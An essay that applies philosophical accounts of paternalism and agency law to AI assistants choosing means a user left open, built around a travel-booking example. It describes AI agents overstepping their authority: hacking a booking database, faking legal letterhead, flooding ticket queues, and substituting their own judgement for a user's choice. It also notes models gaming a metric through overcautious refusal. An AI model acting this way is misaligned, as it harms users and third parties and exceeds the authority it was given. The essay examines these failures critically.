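# Is it paternalistic for an AI assistant to choose the means when the user has not specified them?

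## What does a do-what-I-mean assistant decide when a request leaves the method open?

A do-what-I-mean assistant is an AI system that acts on what it thinks its user intends as well as on the literal words of the request. The phrase comes from an older tool that corrected programmers' typing errors, but today's assistants do much more. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a book-length study led from Google DeepMind, defines an advanced AI assistant as an artificial agent with a natural language interface that plans and carries out sequences of actions on a user's behalf, in line with the user's expectations. When a user asks for a refund or a trip, for example, the assistant searches, compares options, fills in the forms and pays.

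Most such requests name a goal but not how to reach it. A request's *open means* are the methods it leaves the assistant to choose from. To book a trip, for example, the assistant has to choose a particular seat on a particular train. It may go by the user's *predicted choice*, the method it expects she would pick if asked now, or by her *deeper interests*, meaning what it thinks is good for her whether or not she would choose it. Going by her deeper interests invites the charge of paternalism, which is roughly interference with a person for her own good. A user who asks for the train and gets a flight can complain simply that the assistant overruled her, but the puzzle here concerns a user who never specified a method.

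### Why requests leave their means open

*Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026), an essay on AI agents that first appeared in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, gives the example of asking a friend for a coffee. She will pour one from the pot or buy one at a café. She will not bring back a bag of raw beans or a cup snatched from a stranger, although the request excluded neither. The essay takes a second example from a 1987 book by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, in which a thirsty person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator. The answer is yes, which is true but useless, because the water is in the cells of the eggplant.

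More detailed instructions do not solve this problem. Schneier and Raghavan hold that no one can list all the caveats and exceptions to a wish. A user who asks for a black coffee from the café on the corner still has not mentioned the size, the most they would pay, how long a queue is too long, or what to do if the café is shut. Each added instruction also leaves its own means open. Well before the list was complete, it would have been quicker for the user to fetch the coffee, so there would be no point in asking.

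A speaker also leaves things out for different reasons. She leaves out any mention of theft because nobody would think to mention it. She leaves out whether she wants the coffee hot or iced, perhaps because she assumes her friend knows. She leaves out which clean mug to use because she does not care. Whoever fills the gaps has to distinguish firm constraints, unspoken preferences and indifference, and the wording of the request does not show which is which.

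People can usually work out what a speaker means when a request leaves details open. Linguists call this skill pragmatics. The hearer draws on the situation, earlier conversation and shared culture, and asks when a guess would be unreliable. Friends still sometimes bring hot coffee to someone who wanted it iced. Schneier and Raghavan add that such mistakes grow more likely the more two people differ in age, culture and background, so a machine may be especially prone to them.

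### How literal compliance goes wrong

An assistant could avoid guessing through *literal compliance*, which means doing anything that satisfies the words of a request, even if the user would object to it. Folklore has many examples. Tithonus's lover requested immortality for him but forgot to request eternal youth, so he lived on and withered with age.

Schneier and Raghavan sort the modern cases into two kinds and name the misreading after Dionysus, who gave King Midas exactly the golden touch he asked for. A user who is tired of spam calls tells an agent to deal with them, and the agent has the phone company change her number. This stops the spam, but it also stops calls from her dentist and her sister. Another user wants her money back for a bad toaster, and the agent sends the shop a legal threat on fake letterhead. She will presumably have to answer for it. In both cases, the harm falls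 on the user the agent was helping.

Their other kind of failure, which can occur in the same task as the first, is named after the Golem of Prague, a clay guardian that went too far in protecting its community. The system has the right goal but pursues it without regard for the damage it does along the way. If an airline's site shows a flight as sold out, the agent might break into the booking database and force a reservation. If a concert has an online waiting room, the agent might rent servers to pose as millions of buyers and crowd out everyone else. The user gets what she wanted, but most of the harm falls on other people.

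These cases are invented, but real assistants do have the latitude that makes them possible. Schneier and Raghavan attribute it to the harness, the ordinary code around a model that gives it tools such as a browser or a payment service and lets it keep working without checking back. They cite the programmer Simon Willison, who asked Anthropic's Fable model to track down a stray scroll bar in a web application. While he was away, it opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot tools, built a page to reproduce the bug and started a local web server to collect measurements. It found the bug and did no harm, but Willison, who called the model "relentlessly proactive", had asked for none of those steps. Gabriel and colleagues make the general point that the more autonomously an assistant works, the more room there is for accidents caused by instructions that the user specified badly or the assistant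 misinterpreted.

As a remedy, Schneier and Raghavan propose a "Genie coefficient" (a pun on the Gini coefficient of inequality), which would measure the gap between what a user asked an AI system to do and what it did. The system would be judged against what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. Testers would give each task a tempting shortcut that fits the words but that a reasonable person would reject, or set the same request in several contexts that call for different responses. They would run one model in several harnesses, score the Dionysus and golem failures separately and together, base the score on the system's worst behaviour, and weight each failure by the harm it would do. They would also have to check for excessive caution, since a model could earn a perfect score by refusing, stalling or asking too many clarifying questions. Schneier and Raghavan give no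 formula and report no results, and they expect the first versions to be crude.

Even a good version would leave much of this question unanswered. The reasonable-person test rules out the raw beans and the hacked database, but nearly any request still leaves several methods that a reasonable person could accept, and the assistant has to choose among them.

### Where "do what I mean" comes from

"Do what I mean" began as the name of a software package, DWIM. Warren Teitelman, a computer scientist at Bolt, Beranek and Newman, wrote it for the firm's version of the programming language Lisp, which later became Interlisp. *Background and Acknowledgements*, the front matter of the 1983 Interlisp manual edited by Michael Sannella, dates the package to 1968, while Teitelman recalled 1970 in *History of Interlisp* (2008). The earlier date looks safer, because *Toward a Programming Laboratory* (Teitelman,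 1969) already described a system that corrected errors using the user's previous instructions.

In 1960, a Fortran compiler reported that Teitelman had misspelled the word DIMENSION on line 70, then stopped. Teitelman thought that if the compiler could identify the word, it should have accepted it and continued. To him, it was as though the computer were a parent sending him to his room for making a mistake. So DWIM started as a protest against being treated like a child by a program that took his input literally.

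Teitelman got the idea for the fix one night while using a teletype with sticking keys. Any competent Lisp programmer looking over his shoulder would have known what he was trying to type, even without knowing what the program was for. He therefore changed the Lisp interpreter so that when it could not find a name, it called a routine instead of reporting an error. The routine searched a list of names suited to the context and scored each by its distance from what the user had typed. If the two differed only by a doubled letter or a transposed pair, DWIM made the correction without asking. Otherwise it offered the closest match for approval, and if nobody replied within a set interval, it defaulted to yes or no depending on how close the match was. It printed a message about the change and continued the computation.

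Teitelman and Masinter, in *The Interlisp Programming Environment* (1981), later presented the package as one instance of a system-wide philosophy. Under that philosophy, users may leave out parameters, and the system fills in reasonable values. Users should feel that they are conversing with an agent that interprets their requests from context and doesn't stop them to ask for obvious information. Teitelman (1972) had already described the user as addressing the system through an active intermediary, which is also a fair description of a present-day assistant.

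Critics complained that Teitelman had tuned the package to his own typing mistakes, and said that DWIM stood for "Do What Teitelman Means". People still repeat the joke after the software has gone out of use, because any system that supplies "reasonable" values needs a standard for what is reasonable, and that standard has to come from somewhere.

### What changes when the missing value is a purchase

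DWIM's designers had a good argument that its guesses were harmless. The Interlisp-D Reference Manual's chapter *DWIM* argues that "no harm is done" even when a correction is wrong, because an error had already occurred and the user would have had to step in anyway. She could stop the computation, reverse the change with UNDO and make the right correction herself. The chapter's one exception is a mistaken correction that starts a destructive computation and loses information before the user can interrupt, which it reports had not yet been observed. Users who wanted more control could choose CAUTIOUS mode, in which DWIM asked before most corrections, over TRUSTING mode, in which it mostly went ahead.

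The missing value may also belong to a purchase, a message or a medical appointment. "Order more printer ink" leaves out the brand, the quantity and the seller, and once the assistant fills them in and places the order, the user's money is spent. "Tell Sam I can't come tonight" leaves out the reason. If the assistant supplies one, such as "she isn't feeling well", it tells Sam something about the user's health in her name, and Sam will have read it even if she later corrects it. "Get me an appointment about my knee" leaves out the clinic, the doctor and the date. A doctor the patient has never met may be free tomorrow, while the one who knows her history is not free for three weeks, and sensible patients would disagree about which to take.

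The stakes are higher for an assistant than for DWIM, but two other differences matter more for paternalism. First, a programmer who typed PRETTYPRNT meant PRETTYPRINT, so DWIM only had to recover an existing intention. The patient with the bad knee may have had no intention about the clinic. Second, if she had none, whoever chooses for her is making a decision, and needs some view of what matters to her or what is good for her. DWIM never needed such a view. According to the Interlisp-D Reference Manual, it handled errors that another programmer could fix without any information about the program's purpose.

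The other difference is what would have happened without the guess. In Interlisp, the program would have halted. An appointment request that names no doctor is not an error, and if the assistant did nothing, the patient would choose a doctor herself. So a bad guess can leave her worse off than no guess, and even a good guess makes a choice she would otherwise have made. Daly (2023), in *DWIM reference in Lisp In Small Pieces*, a mailing-list post, quotes a Lisp textbook's warning that this sort of leniency is dangerous because it hides errors that would otherwise be easy to detect. Similarly, when an assistant completes a request smoothly, the patient may not notice that there was a choice to make.

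### The Paris booking

Suppose Nadia, who lives in London, writes to her assistant, "Book my travel to Paris for Tuesday's meeting." She usually takes the early flight. The assistant's records suggest that she sleeps badly before early flights.

- **Version A.** The assistant books the early flight, because that is what she would pick.
- **Version B.** The assistant books the train on the evening before, with a hotel, because that is better for her, though she would pick the flight.
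- **Version C.** The assistant picks a seat row, a matter on which Nadia has no view.

Her words fix the city and the meeting. Common sense adds that she must arrive before it starts and that the assistant may not steal the ticket. Flight or train, Monday or Tuesday, the fare and the seat all remain open. None of the three versions is a golem failure, and a stranger who read only Nadia's message could accept any of them as a fair response to it. (A colleague who knew her habits might well say that "my travel" meant the usual flight. That would count against Version B, but it takes knowledge of Nadia to see it.)

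Version B is not a misunderstanding either. The assistant correctly predicts that she would choose the flight but books the train anyway. It may even be right about her sleep, although records that "suggest" a pattern are weak evidence. She also loses a night at home by taking the evening train, and the records may not show that she values it. Better predictions of what she would pick would not change Version B, because the assistant did not base the booking on them.

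### Autonomy and the objection

Version B might infringe Nadia's autonomy, which has two relevant senses. Autonomy can mean the capacity to form preferences, weigh reasons and act on the result, or the right to decide matters that are one's own. Someone can violate the right without weakening the capacity, and the capacity can weaken without any violation of the right. If a housemate opens your letters and answers them sensibly on your behalf, you are as able to run your life as before, but the housemate has decided things that were yours to decide. If you freely hand every decision to a trusted friend for ten years, the friend violates no right of yours, but you may end up out of practice at deciding.

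One hotel booking will not damage Nadia's capacity to govern herself, though a lifetime of such bookings might. If she has a complaint about Version B, it rests on her right to govern herself. How she gets to Paris and what she will put up with to sleep at home on Monday seem to be her decisions.

The paternalism objection is that when a request leaves the means open and the assistant chooses them by its own view of what is good for the user, it decides a matter that is hers to decide. This is a *substitution of judgement*. It is paternalistic, where it might otherwise be merely careless or self-serving, because the assistant does it for her sake. The objection still applies if the choice turns out well for her, because it concerns who was entitled to choose.

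## Is it paternalism if the user never said how?

Nadia asked for travel to Paris without saying how she wanted to get there. This matters because the usual short definitions of paternalism require acting against someone's will. Gerald Dworkin opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* by defining it as interference with a person against their will, on the ground that it will benefit or protect them. By that definition, the assistant in Version B seems to have an easy defence, because Nadia did not refuse the evening train. But Dworkin's formal analysis, later in the same entry, does not mention going against anyone's will.

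### Dworkin's three conditions

On that analysis, one person acts paternalistically towards another, by doing something or by omitting to do it, when three conditions hold:

1. The act or omission interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
2. The first person acts without the other's consent.
3. The first person acts only because she believes that this will improve the other's welfare (or stop it getting worse), or will in some way promote the other's interests, values or good.

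Dworkin's second condition is that the person has not consented, which is different from her having refused. She may do neither, for instance because she does not know what is going on. Nadia is in this position while the assistant books the Monday train, so her silence is no defence under this condition. But she did ask for a booking, which might be a defence. If that request covered any reasonable journey, she consented to all three versions. But if it covered only the trip, and each further choice needed its own consent, she consented to none of them, not even the one where the assistant chose the seat row. How far consent to a task extends to the means is a separate question, so for now we can assume that Nadia's request did not amount to consent to any particular journey.

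Version B as described fits the third condition because sleep was the assistant's only reason for avoiding the early flight. Dworkin notes that the word "only" can cause trouble, because people often act for several reasons at once. If the early flight were also unreliable, the assistant would have an ordinary reason to avoid it. Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, is inclined to call an act with mixed motives paternalistic if concern for the person's good would have been enough by itself, and less inclined if that concern was just one factor.

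Whether Version A meets the third condition depends on why the assistant books the flight. If it does so because it thinks people are better off when they get what they want, it meets the condition, since it is acting on a view about Nadia's welfare. It does not meet the condition if it books the flight because the choice is hers. In Version C, choosing a row near the door to save her a wait is done for her good, but taking whichever row is free has nothing to do with her good.

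Dworkin calls the first condition the trickiest. His clear cases of interference are threats of force, lies, imposed requirements and withholding information that a person has a right to. Version B involves no threat or lie. He also gives two doubtful cases. In one, a father who distrusts a child's sense with money leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to spend it in the first child's interests. The father does not seem to interfere with the child's liberty or autonomy, because the child had no legal claim to the money. In the other, a wife hides her sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal, and Dworkin leaves open whether this is interference. But the father and the wife are both disposing of their own property. In Version B, the money and the Monday evening belong to Nadia, so the case for calling it interference is stronger.

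Version B goes further than a nudge, which is a change in how options are presented that steers people without forbidding anything or significantly changing their incentives. The standard example is a cafeteria that puts the healthy food at eye level but leaves diners to pick up their own lunch. Dworkin thinks nudges generally fail his first condition, because something like a warning label on a cigarette packet does not interfere with the smoker's liberty or autonomy. An assistant that listed the evening train first and waited for Nadia to choose would be nudging her, but in Version B the assistant has already bought the ticket.

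So whether Version B interferes with her depends on whether she had the right to choose the journey. Dworkin accepts that if applying a condition requires settling a moral question like this, paternalism is not a purely descriptive concept. Two people could agree on every fact about the booking and still disagree about whether it was paternalistic.

### Paternalism without a closed option

The philosophers Seana Shiffrin and Jonathan Quong, who deny that paternalism must restrict liberty, explain more directly what is wrong with Version B.

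In a 2000 essay on contract law, Shiffrin denies that a paternalist must be moved by the other person's welfare. In the passage that Groll quotes, she holds that behaviour may be paternalist if its motive is simply that one knows better than another person about something she has authority to do herself, or could do it better. The wrong is to substitute one's own judgement or agency for hers in a matter within her control. *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (Cholbi 2016) quotes Shiffrin's description of this as an "intrusion into and insult to" a person's range of agency.

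On this account it does not matter that Nadia could still cancel the train and book the flight. How she travels is within her control, and the assistant replaced her assessment with its own because it rated its own more highly. But Shiffrin's wording is very broad. Most assistants can fill in a booking form faster than their users, so if being better at a task were enough, every competent helper would be a paternalist. A request for help keeps the helper from being one. Cholbi explains that when a person consents, her own judgement supports what the helper does, so the helper has not replaced it, even if he privately thinks his is better.

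Quong argues in a 2011 book that the core of paternalism is a negative judgement about someone's ability to advance her own interests. The supposed weakness may lie in her practical reasoning, her willpower or how she manages her emotions. The paternalist need not feel superior, since a smoker who hides a friend's cigarettes may know that his own willpower is no better. Quong considers paternalism presumptively wrong because it treats an adult as though she could not pursue her own good, and so lowers her standing as a free and equal person.

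On this account, too, an act can be paternalistic without removing an option. Cholbi gives the example of a woman who bribes a man to do what is good for him because she thinks he reasons badly. The bribe removes none of his options and adds money to one of them. Cholbi argues that it is still paternalistic, because it gives the man a reason unrelated to the merits of what she wants him to do.

Whether Version B is paternalistic on Quong's account depends on what sort of mistake the assistant expected Nadia to make. She may know that she sleeps badly before early flights and book them anyway, because she can never bring herself to leave on a Monday. If the assistant books the train for that reason, it relies on a low estimate of her willpower. Or she may never have noticed the pattern. Then she lacks information, which is no reflection on her abilities, and Quong's charge is harder to make.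 Shiffrin's still holds, because the assistant acted on the grounds that it knew better. It could have told her about the pattern instead. Cholbi says that giving someone reasons usually avoids the charge of paternalism, since it gives them a chance to use their own judgement, and Nadia never got that chance.

Any account that rests on a negative judgement faces the difficulty that the judgement may be true. Nadia might readily agree that she is hopeless about sleep. Groll admits that paternalists are often justified in expecting a poor choice, and calls it a hard question why their interference should still be wrong. Fox (2019) also criticises accounts that define paternalistic actions by a negative judgement behind them.

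A story in Cholbi's *Identity Threat* suggests an answer. Tina wants her sister Ursula to go to the more demanding of two universities, so she offers to post both applications and sends the one for the less demanding university late. Ursula may concede that Tina knows more about education without conceding that Tina is entitled to guide her choices. Similarly, Nadia can admit the weakness without granting anyone a right to plan around it. This answer supports Shiffrin more than Quong because it depends mainly on whose choice it was and little on any low opinion of the person choosing.

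### The argument from silence

All of this assumes that the assistant overrode a choice of Nadia's. A defender of Version B can reply that she had not chosen between the Monday train and the Tuesday flight, so there was no choice to override.

Many published definitions support the defender. Groll collects five of them and argues that each requires the paternalist to act contrary to the other person's will. Tom Beauchamp defines paternalism in terms of overriding someone's autonomous choices or actions, and Richard Arneson in terms of restricting liberty against a person's present will or prior commitment. For David Archard, the paternalist discounts the other person's belief that the paternalist's behaviour does not promote her good. Nadia had made no choice or commitment, and she had no belief about the train because she had never considered it.

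The defender can add that somebody had to choose, since any trip to Paris requires a particular means of travel, but this point is weak. The assistant could have picked the journey Nadia would have picked, or asked her. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced nudges, similarly argue that a decision about how to arrange the food in a cafeteria is inevitable, and that any arrangement makes some choices more likely. But the manager need not arrange the food by what is good for the diners.

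Groll replies to the main argument with the case of Bob, who has had a stroke and needs a feeding tube to survive. Bob is competent, and if he understood the operation and refused it, his doctor would have to accept the refusal. Suppose Bob does not yet know he needs the tube, and so has no view about it. The doctor cannot avoid the charge of paternalism by withholding this information and operating before Bob finds out. In Groll's more realistic case, Sabina secretly pays down her friend Ernest's debts. He would be very upset to learn of it, but he has never considered the possibility, so she does not act against any will of his. If a person's silence always ruled out paternalism, anyone could avoid it by acting before that person had time to form an opinion.

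The defender might amend the definition, so that paternalism means acting against what a person wills or would will if asked. This handles the cases of Bob and Ernest, though Groll worries that it may make too many actions paternalistic. But it doesn't help the defender with Version B, because the assistant predicted that Nadia would pick the flight. So the defender has to choose between a definition under which Bob's doctor did not act paternalistically and one under which the booking was paternalistic.

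Groll's examples show that silence alone does not excuse the assistant. They leave open whether Nadia's request for a trip did, because Bob had not asked for an operation and Ernest had not asked Sabina for anything.

### Doing what someone wants for the wrong reason

Groll also changes the story so that Ernest badly wants Sabina to pay his debts but has not yet asked her. She pays them without considering what he wants. Ernest gets his wish only by luck, and Groll thinks Sabina still shows a paternalistic attitude. The problem therefore cannot be that she acts against his will.

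He explains it by distinguishing two ways a person's will can decide a matter. A will is *structurally decisive* when it works like an order, settling what to do and making what is good for the person irrelevant. It is *substantially decisive* when it counts as part of the person's good and outweighs everything else. Carl, another patient who needs a feeding tube, has never been competent to make medical decisions. The person deciding for him may weigh his wishes as part of his good and refuse the operation because Carl so clearly does not want it. Bob's doctor could decide against surgery in the same way, but Bob could still protest, "It was not your decision to make!", even though he got what he wanted.

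Groll concludes that a person acts paternalistically when she acts for another's good without treating the other's will as structurally decisive. Two assistants could differ on this point and still both book Nadia's early flight, as in Version A. The first stops deliberating once it has predicted her choice. The second scores every journey for her wellbeing, adds a large bonus for getting what she wants, and finds that the flight scores highest. After she has slept badly for a fortnight, the second might book the evening train for her next trip, while the first would book the flight again. The second was following the policy of Version B from the start, even though its scores happened to favour the flight the first time.

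Groll accepts that nobody can treat a person's will as structurally decisive if she has no will on the matter, so acting for her good in such a case counts as paternalistic. Nadia hasn't specified the means, and a prediction of what she would choose is not yet her choice. On a strict reading, Groll's criterion could therefore count even a well-behaved assistant in Version A as paternalistic if it acts for her good. Groll mentions an alternative reading based on what the agent takes the other person's will to be, and on that reading the assistant in Version A is not paternalistic.

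Choosing the seat row in Version C resembles buying a present. Someone who buys a present for a friend acts for her good without waiting for instructions, and Groll does not want to call the buyer a paternalist. He suggests that the buyer relies on the friend's tacit permission, which she withdraws if the buyer insists on buying things she hates. An assistant that picks Nadia a comfortable row could rely on a similar permission.

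Groll also denies that all paternalism is impermissible, and he compares two employers to show when it is. Eleanor bans trans fats from her company's cafeteria for her employees' good, although a survey found that they all opposed a ban. Zella introduces the same ban after her employees petition for it on health grounds and persuade her. Both act for their employees' good, and neither thinks she needs their permission. But Groll thinks Eleanor acts impermissibly and Zella does not, because only Eleanor acts out of an expectation that her employees will judge badly. Version B is like Eleanor's ban, since the assistant passes over the flight because it expects Nadia to make a poor choice, whereas nobody expects her to choose a seat row badly.

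Groll prefers this explanation to one based on authority, partly because talk of rights seems to him out of place in Eleanor's cafeteria. It seems less out of place when the money and the evening are Nadia's. Elsewhere, Groll does claim that hard paternalism, which interferes even with informed and voluntary choices, always infringes a competent adult's right to be the only one who acts solely or overridingly for that adult's own good. *On the Normative Connection Between Paternalism and Rights* argues that he has picked out the wrong right. The dispute would matter if Nadia's employer were paying for the trip. She could not then complain about her money, but under Groll's right she could still complain that the assistant had taken charge of her sleep.

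### Taking a decision that nobody has made

A more direct reply to the argument from silence is that the assistant made Nadia's decision for her, even though it did not overturn one she had already made. Suppose two parents leave the name blank on their baby's birth form while they think it over. The grandmother posting the form for them fills in a sensible name, to spare them any later regret. She has not overridden a choice, because they had not made one, but it would be odd to tell them they had lost nothing.

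The reply may be too broad. If it is wrong to take any undecided matter out of a person's hands, then the assistant wrongs Nadia when it picks her seat row. But people can lack a view for different reasons. Nadia doesn't care which row she gets, but if asked whether she would like to leave on Monday evening, she would answer at once. A better test is whether she would want to make the decision herself if she noticed that it was open.

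This test differs from predicting what she would choose. The patient with the bad knee may have no settled preference about which doctor to see, so an assistant could study her records for a year and find nothing to predict. She might still want to choose for herself, and an assistant that picked the doctor would then take that decision away from her, even though it overrode no existing or predicted choice.

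Even if the reply succeeds, it doesn't settle how serious the wrong is. Cholbi ranks interference by which of three rational powers it affects. Recognition is the power to identify options worth considering, discrimination is the power to select among them, and satisfaction is the power to find the means to whatever one has selected. In his story, Tina's plan involving the late application interferes only with satisfaction. She could instead exaggerate the nightlife near the university she prefers, which would interfere with discrimination. Or she could throw away the other university's mailings so that Ursula hardly considers it, which would interfere with recognition and be the worst of the three. Cholbi argues that interference with means is the mildest because anyone with the same end and the same resources would face much the same choice of means, so the choice reveals little about who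 a person is.

Still, an assistant can do more than minor wrong when it chooses means the user left open, because the choice may not be only about means. In Version B, Nadia may value both the night at home and the better sleep. Deciding which matters more is an exercise of discrimination, even when the assistant does it by booking travel. Repeated bookings could also affect recognition, since a user new to the route whose assistant always books the train may never learn that there is a convenient flight. Cholbi adds that his ranking holds only for a given end. Someone may mind interference with how she gets to her church more than with which brand of pasta she buys.

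### Can software have a paternalistic motive?

Dworkin's third condition requires a belief, Quong's account requires a judgement, and Groll's criterion requires acting for the sake of someone's good. If an assistant has no beliefs or motives, these accounts do not straightforwardly apply to it.

One response is to use a thinner idea of motive. In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, Danaher defines a personal AI assistant as a program that can act in a goal-directed way. Given a target, such as the best restaurant nearby, it selects the option that does best on a specific metric. Such a program need not have a mind for us to ask what would have changed its selection. If altering Nadia's sleep records while keeping her predicted choice fixed switches the booking from the train to the flight, then her sleep explains the train. The same test would distinguish the two assistants that both booked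 the early flight. It identifies the rule behind the booking, which is enough to tell Version A from Version B, but it cannot show disrespect, which Quong and Groll think is what makes paternalism wrong.

Cholbi also compares paternalism with cruelty. We explain cruelty by describing the attitudes of a typical cruel person, yet people can be cruel by accident or through ignorance. Likewise, a paternalist need not realise that his kindness rests on a low opinion of someone. But even accidental cruelty requires a creature capable of attitudes, which is why hail that flattens a garden isn't cruel. Extending Cholbi's point to a system with no attitudes would need a further argument.

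The other response is to look for the judgement among the people who made the assistant. Suppose its developer trains it to put users' sleep ahead of their habits because the staff believe that users neglect their sleep. That is an ordinary human belief with a benevolent motive. Dworkin's examples of paternalism include rules and policies as well as individual acts, and an official can enforce a helmet law without having any opinion about motorcyclists. It also doesn't matter that the developer has never heard of Nadia, since Eleanor's low opinion was of her employees as a group.

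This works only if somebody adopted the policy. An assistant might come to favour rest because of patterns in its training data, or because the people rating its answers liked the caring ones, without anyone at the company deciding that users choose badly. The company may then have been careless not to notice, but it was not being paternalistic. If the assistant favours hotel stays because hotels pay the company a commission, Dworkin's third condition fails and Nadia's complaint is about self-dealing. And if Nadia herself had switched on a setting that puts sleep first, the judgement behind the booking would be her own.

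If the assistant chose the train because of an accident in its training, part of Shiffrin's account still applies. Her account also refers to a motive, so the choice does not fully count as paternalism under it. But she also asks whose matter it was, and we can answer that without knowing the assistant's psychology. Nadia's Monday evening was hers to plan, and she did not plan it. She can object to that without knowing whether the ticket resulted from a belief, a policy or an accident.

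### Which accounts catch which versions

The verdicts below are based on the assumptions that Nadia did not consent to a particular journey by making her request, and that either the assistant's selection rule or its developer's policy can count as a motive.

| Account | Version A: the early flight she would pick | Version B: the evening train that is better for her | Version C: a seat row she has no view on |
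|---|---|---|---|
| Dworkin | Not caught, unless the assistant books the flight only for the sake of her welfare | Caught, if the choice of journey is hers by right | Not caught, because choosing the row barely interferes with her autonomy |
| Shiffrin | Not caught, because the assistant defers to the judgement it expects from her | Caught | Not caught, because there is no judgement of hers to replace |
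| Quong | Not caught | Caught if the assistant discounts her reasoning or willpower; doubtful if she only lacks information | Not caught |
| Groll | Not caught if her predicted choice settles the matter; caught if it is one factor in her good | Caught, and impermissible | Caught at most in a permissible form, if the assistant picks the row for her comfort |

Version B can be condemned under all four accounts, although Quong's requires more than a gap in Nadia's knowledge. The accounts differ most on an assistant that gives her the flight she wants because getting it is good for her.

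## Does handing over a task authorise the assistant to choose the means?

So far, Nadia's request has counted only as a request for a trip. A defender of Version B can challenge this with the delegation reply, which holds that someone who asks for a result and says nothing about the method has agreed to let the helper choose one, and cannot complain afterwards that he did. A landlord who tells a plumber to fix a leak has not approved a particular washer, but he would look foolish if he protested that nobody had consulted him about it.

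Delegation would be pointless if every choice within a task needed new permission. The reply also explains why nobody minds Version C. If the reply applies to Version B too, then Nadia consented to the train, so Dworkin's condition about consent is not met and the booking was not paternalistic.

But suppose the plumber rips out the sink and installs a new kitchen, because he thinks the landlord would eat better if he enjoyed cooking. The landlord didn't agree to a new kitchen, even though the leak is fixed and he never said how to fix it. So a request for a result authorises some methods and not others. Its *authorised scope* is the range of actions and decisions that the user has handed to the assistant, expressly or by implication. The defender has to show that the Monday train falls within that scope.

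### Express, implied and hypothetical consent

Nadia would consent expressly if she wrote "Take the evening train" or "You choose, I don't mind when I leave". The second message hands over the choice without naming a journey. She would consent by implication if her words and the situation gave a reasonable hearer grounds to think she was giving permission. Someone who asks a colleague to book her a train, for example, implies that he may enter her name on the booking form. Implied consent is still actual consent, because the person did something that conveyed it.

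Hypothetical consent is different, because it is a prediction that Nadia would have agreed if the assistant had asked. She may have done nothing to convey agreement. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not the Gerald Dworkin of the three conditions) remarked that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Yet hypothetical consent sometimes seems to matter. If doctors treating an unconscious man know that his faith would lead him to refuse a blood transfusion, they have a reason to withhold it.

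David Enoch tries to explain both reactions in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017). He separates two things people value as autonomy: sovereignty, which is having the final say over what is yours, and non-alienation, which is living in line with your deep commitments. Enoch argues that hypothetical consent can matter when non-alienation is at stake, but that sovereignty calls for actual consent. The unconscious man cannot exercise his sovereignty, but his doctors can still keep his treatment in line with his faith. A neighbour who borrows your car without asking, correctly certain that you would have said yes, has done nothing contrary to your commitments, but you can still tell him that he should have asked.

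Nadia's case looks more like the car. She is awake and has a phone, and the money and the evening are hers. Few people have deep commitments about trains, though the booking might disturb some other deep commitment of hers, such as a promise to spend Monday evenings with her father. On Enoch's view, hypothetical consent would do little to justify Version B even if the assistant had it, and the assistant doesn't have it, because it predicts that she would pick the flight.

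Nadia might agree to the train if she had seen her sleep records and thought about them calmly, as the defender could argue, but that is no evidence of what she left to the assistant when she sent the message. If we imagine enough improvements to her knowledge and mood, we could say she would consent to almost any booking.

Predictions can still be evidence of implied consent, which supports Version A. If someone who always takes the early flight says "book my travel" to an assistant that has booked it for her many times, she has probably conveyed that she wants the usual. The prediction then helps the assistant interpret a permission she actually gave. People who act on behalf of others have long faced the question of how far such permissions extend, and three professions have written down their answers.

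### The agent's reasonable reading

In law, an agent acts on behalf of another person, the principal, and subject to that person's control. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's account of US common law on the subject, an agent has actual authority to act in a certain way if she reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed to her, that he wishes her to do so. Her authority covers what he named or implied, and also acts necessary or incidental to achieving his objectives. The Restatement treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, so it does not make Nadia's assistant a legal agent, but its test of authority is a useful model.

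Under the test, an agent who knows what the principal meant must follow that meaning. She may rely on what a reasonable person in her position would understand only when she doesn't know. This is stricter than the reasonable-person standard in Schneier and Raghavan's Genie coefficient, because an assistant that knows Nadia's habits has less discretion than a stranger would.

The assistant's knowledge that Nadia would pick the flight does not by itself make Version B unauthorised. The test is whether the principal wishes the agent to act this way, and she may wish the agent to use a judgement that differs from her own. For example, an investor who hires a fund manager would often have picked different shares herself, but she still wants him to buy the ones he picks, because she hired him to choose.

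So the defender needs to show that Nadia hired the assistant in the way the investor hired the manager, and there is little sign that she did. The investor gave the manager the goal of a good return and believes the manager is better at reaching it. Nadia asked for a booking, and nothing in her message suggests that she wanted the assistant's opinion on how to spend Monday night.

The agent's duty of loyalty does not help the defender either. It requires an agent to act for the principal's benefit when she uses her authority, but it does not enlarge that authority, and the Restatement imposes a separate duty to act only within actual authority. If loyalty did enlarge her authority, an agent could do anything to a principal's property that was good for him, and the limits on her authority would have no effect.

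Under agency law, whether an agent had authority depends on the facts at the time it acted. If Nadia wakes up rested in Paris and is delighted, that does not show that the assistant had permission when it booked. A principal can ratify an unauthorised act, which means adopting it afterwards as though she had authorised it, but she would not need to if a good result were enough to authorise the act.

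### Which means belong to the client

US states base their rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Rule 1.2(a) requires a lawyer to abide by the client's decisions about the objectives of the representation and to consult the client about the means. It also allows the lawyer to take any action the client has impliedly authorised. At first sight, this supports the delegation reply, because the client chooses the ends and the lawyer has considerable freedom over the means.

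According to the official comments to the rule, however, clients normally defer to their lawyers on technical, legal and tactical matters, while lawyers usually defer to their clients on expense and harm to third parties. All of these questions concern means, but legal skill can answer only the first group. A litigator knows better than her client which motion to file, but she has no special insight into how much of his savings he should spend on trying to win.

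The rule also reserves some decisions for the client: whether to settle and, in a criminal case, how to plead, whether to waive a jury and whether to testify. Testifying is clearly a means to an acquittal, but the choice belongs to the defendant because he is the one who must tell his story in public and serve the sentence if he is convicted.

Nadia's request divides in the same way. Which website to use, and whether to buy the ticket and the seat in one transaction, are technical matters. How much she pays and how she spends her evening are more like the expenses that lawyers leave to their clients. An assistant that knows the timetable perfectly may still not know how much a night at home is worth to her.

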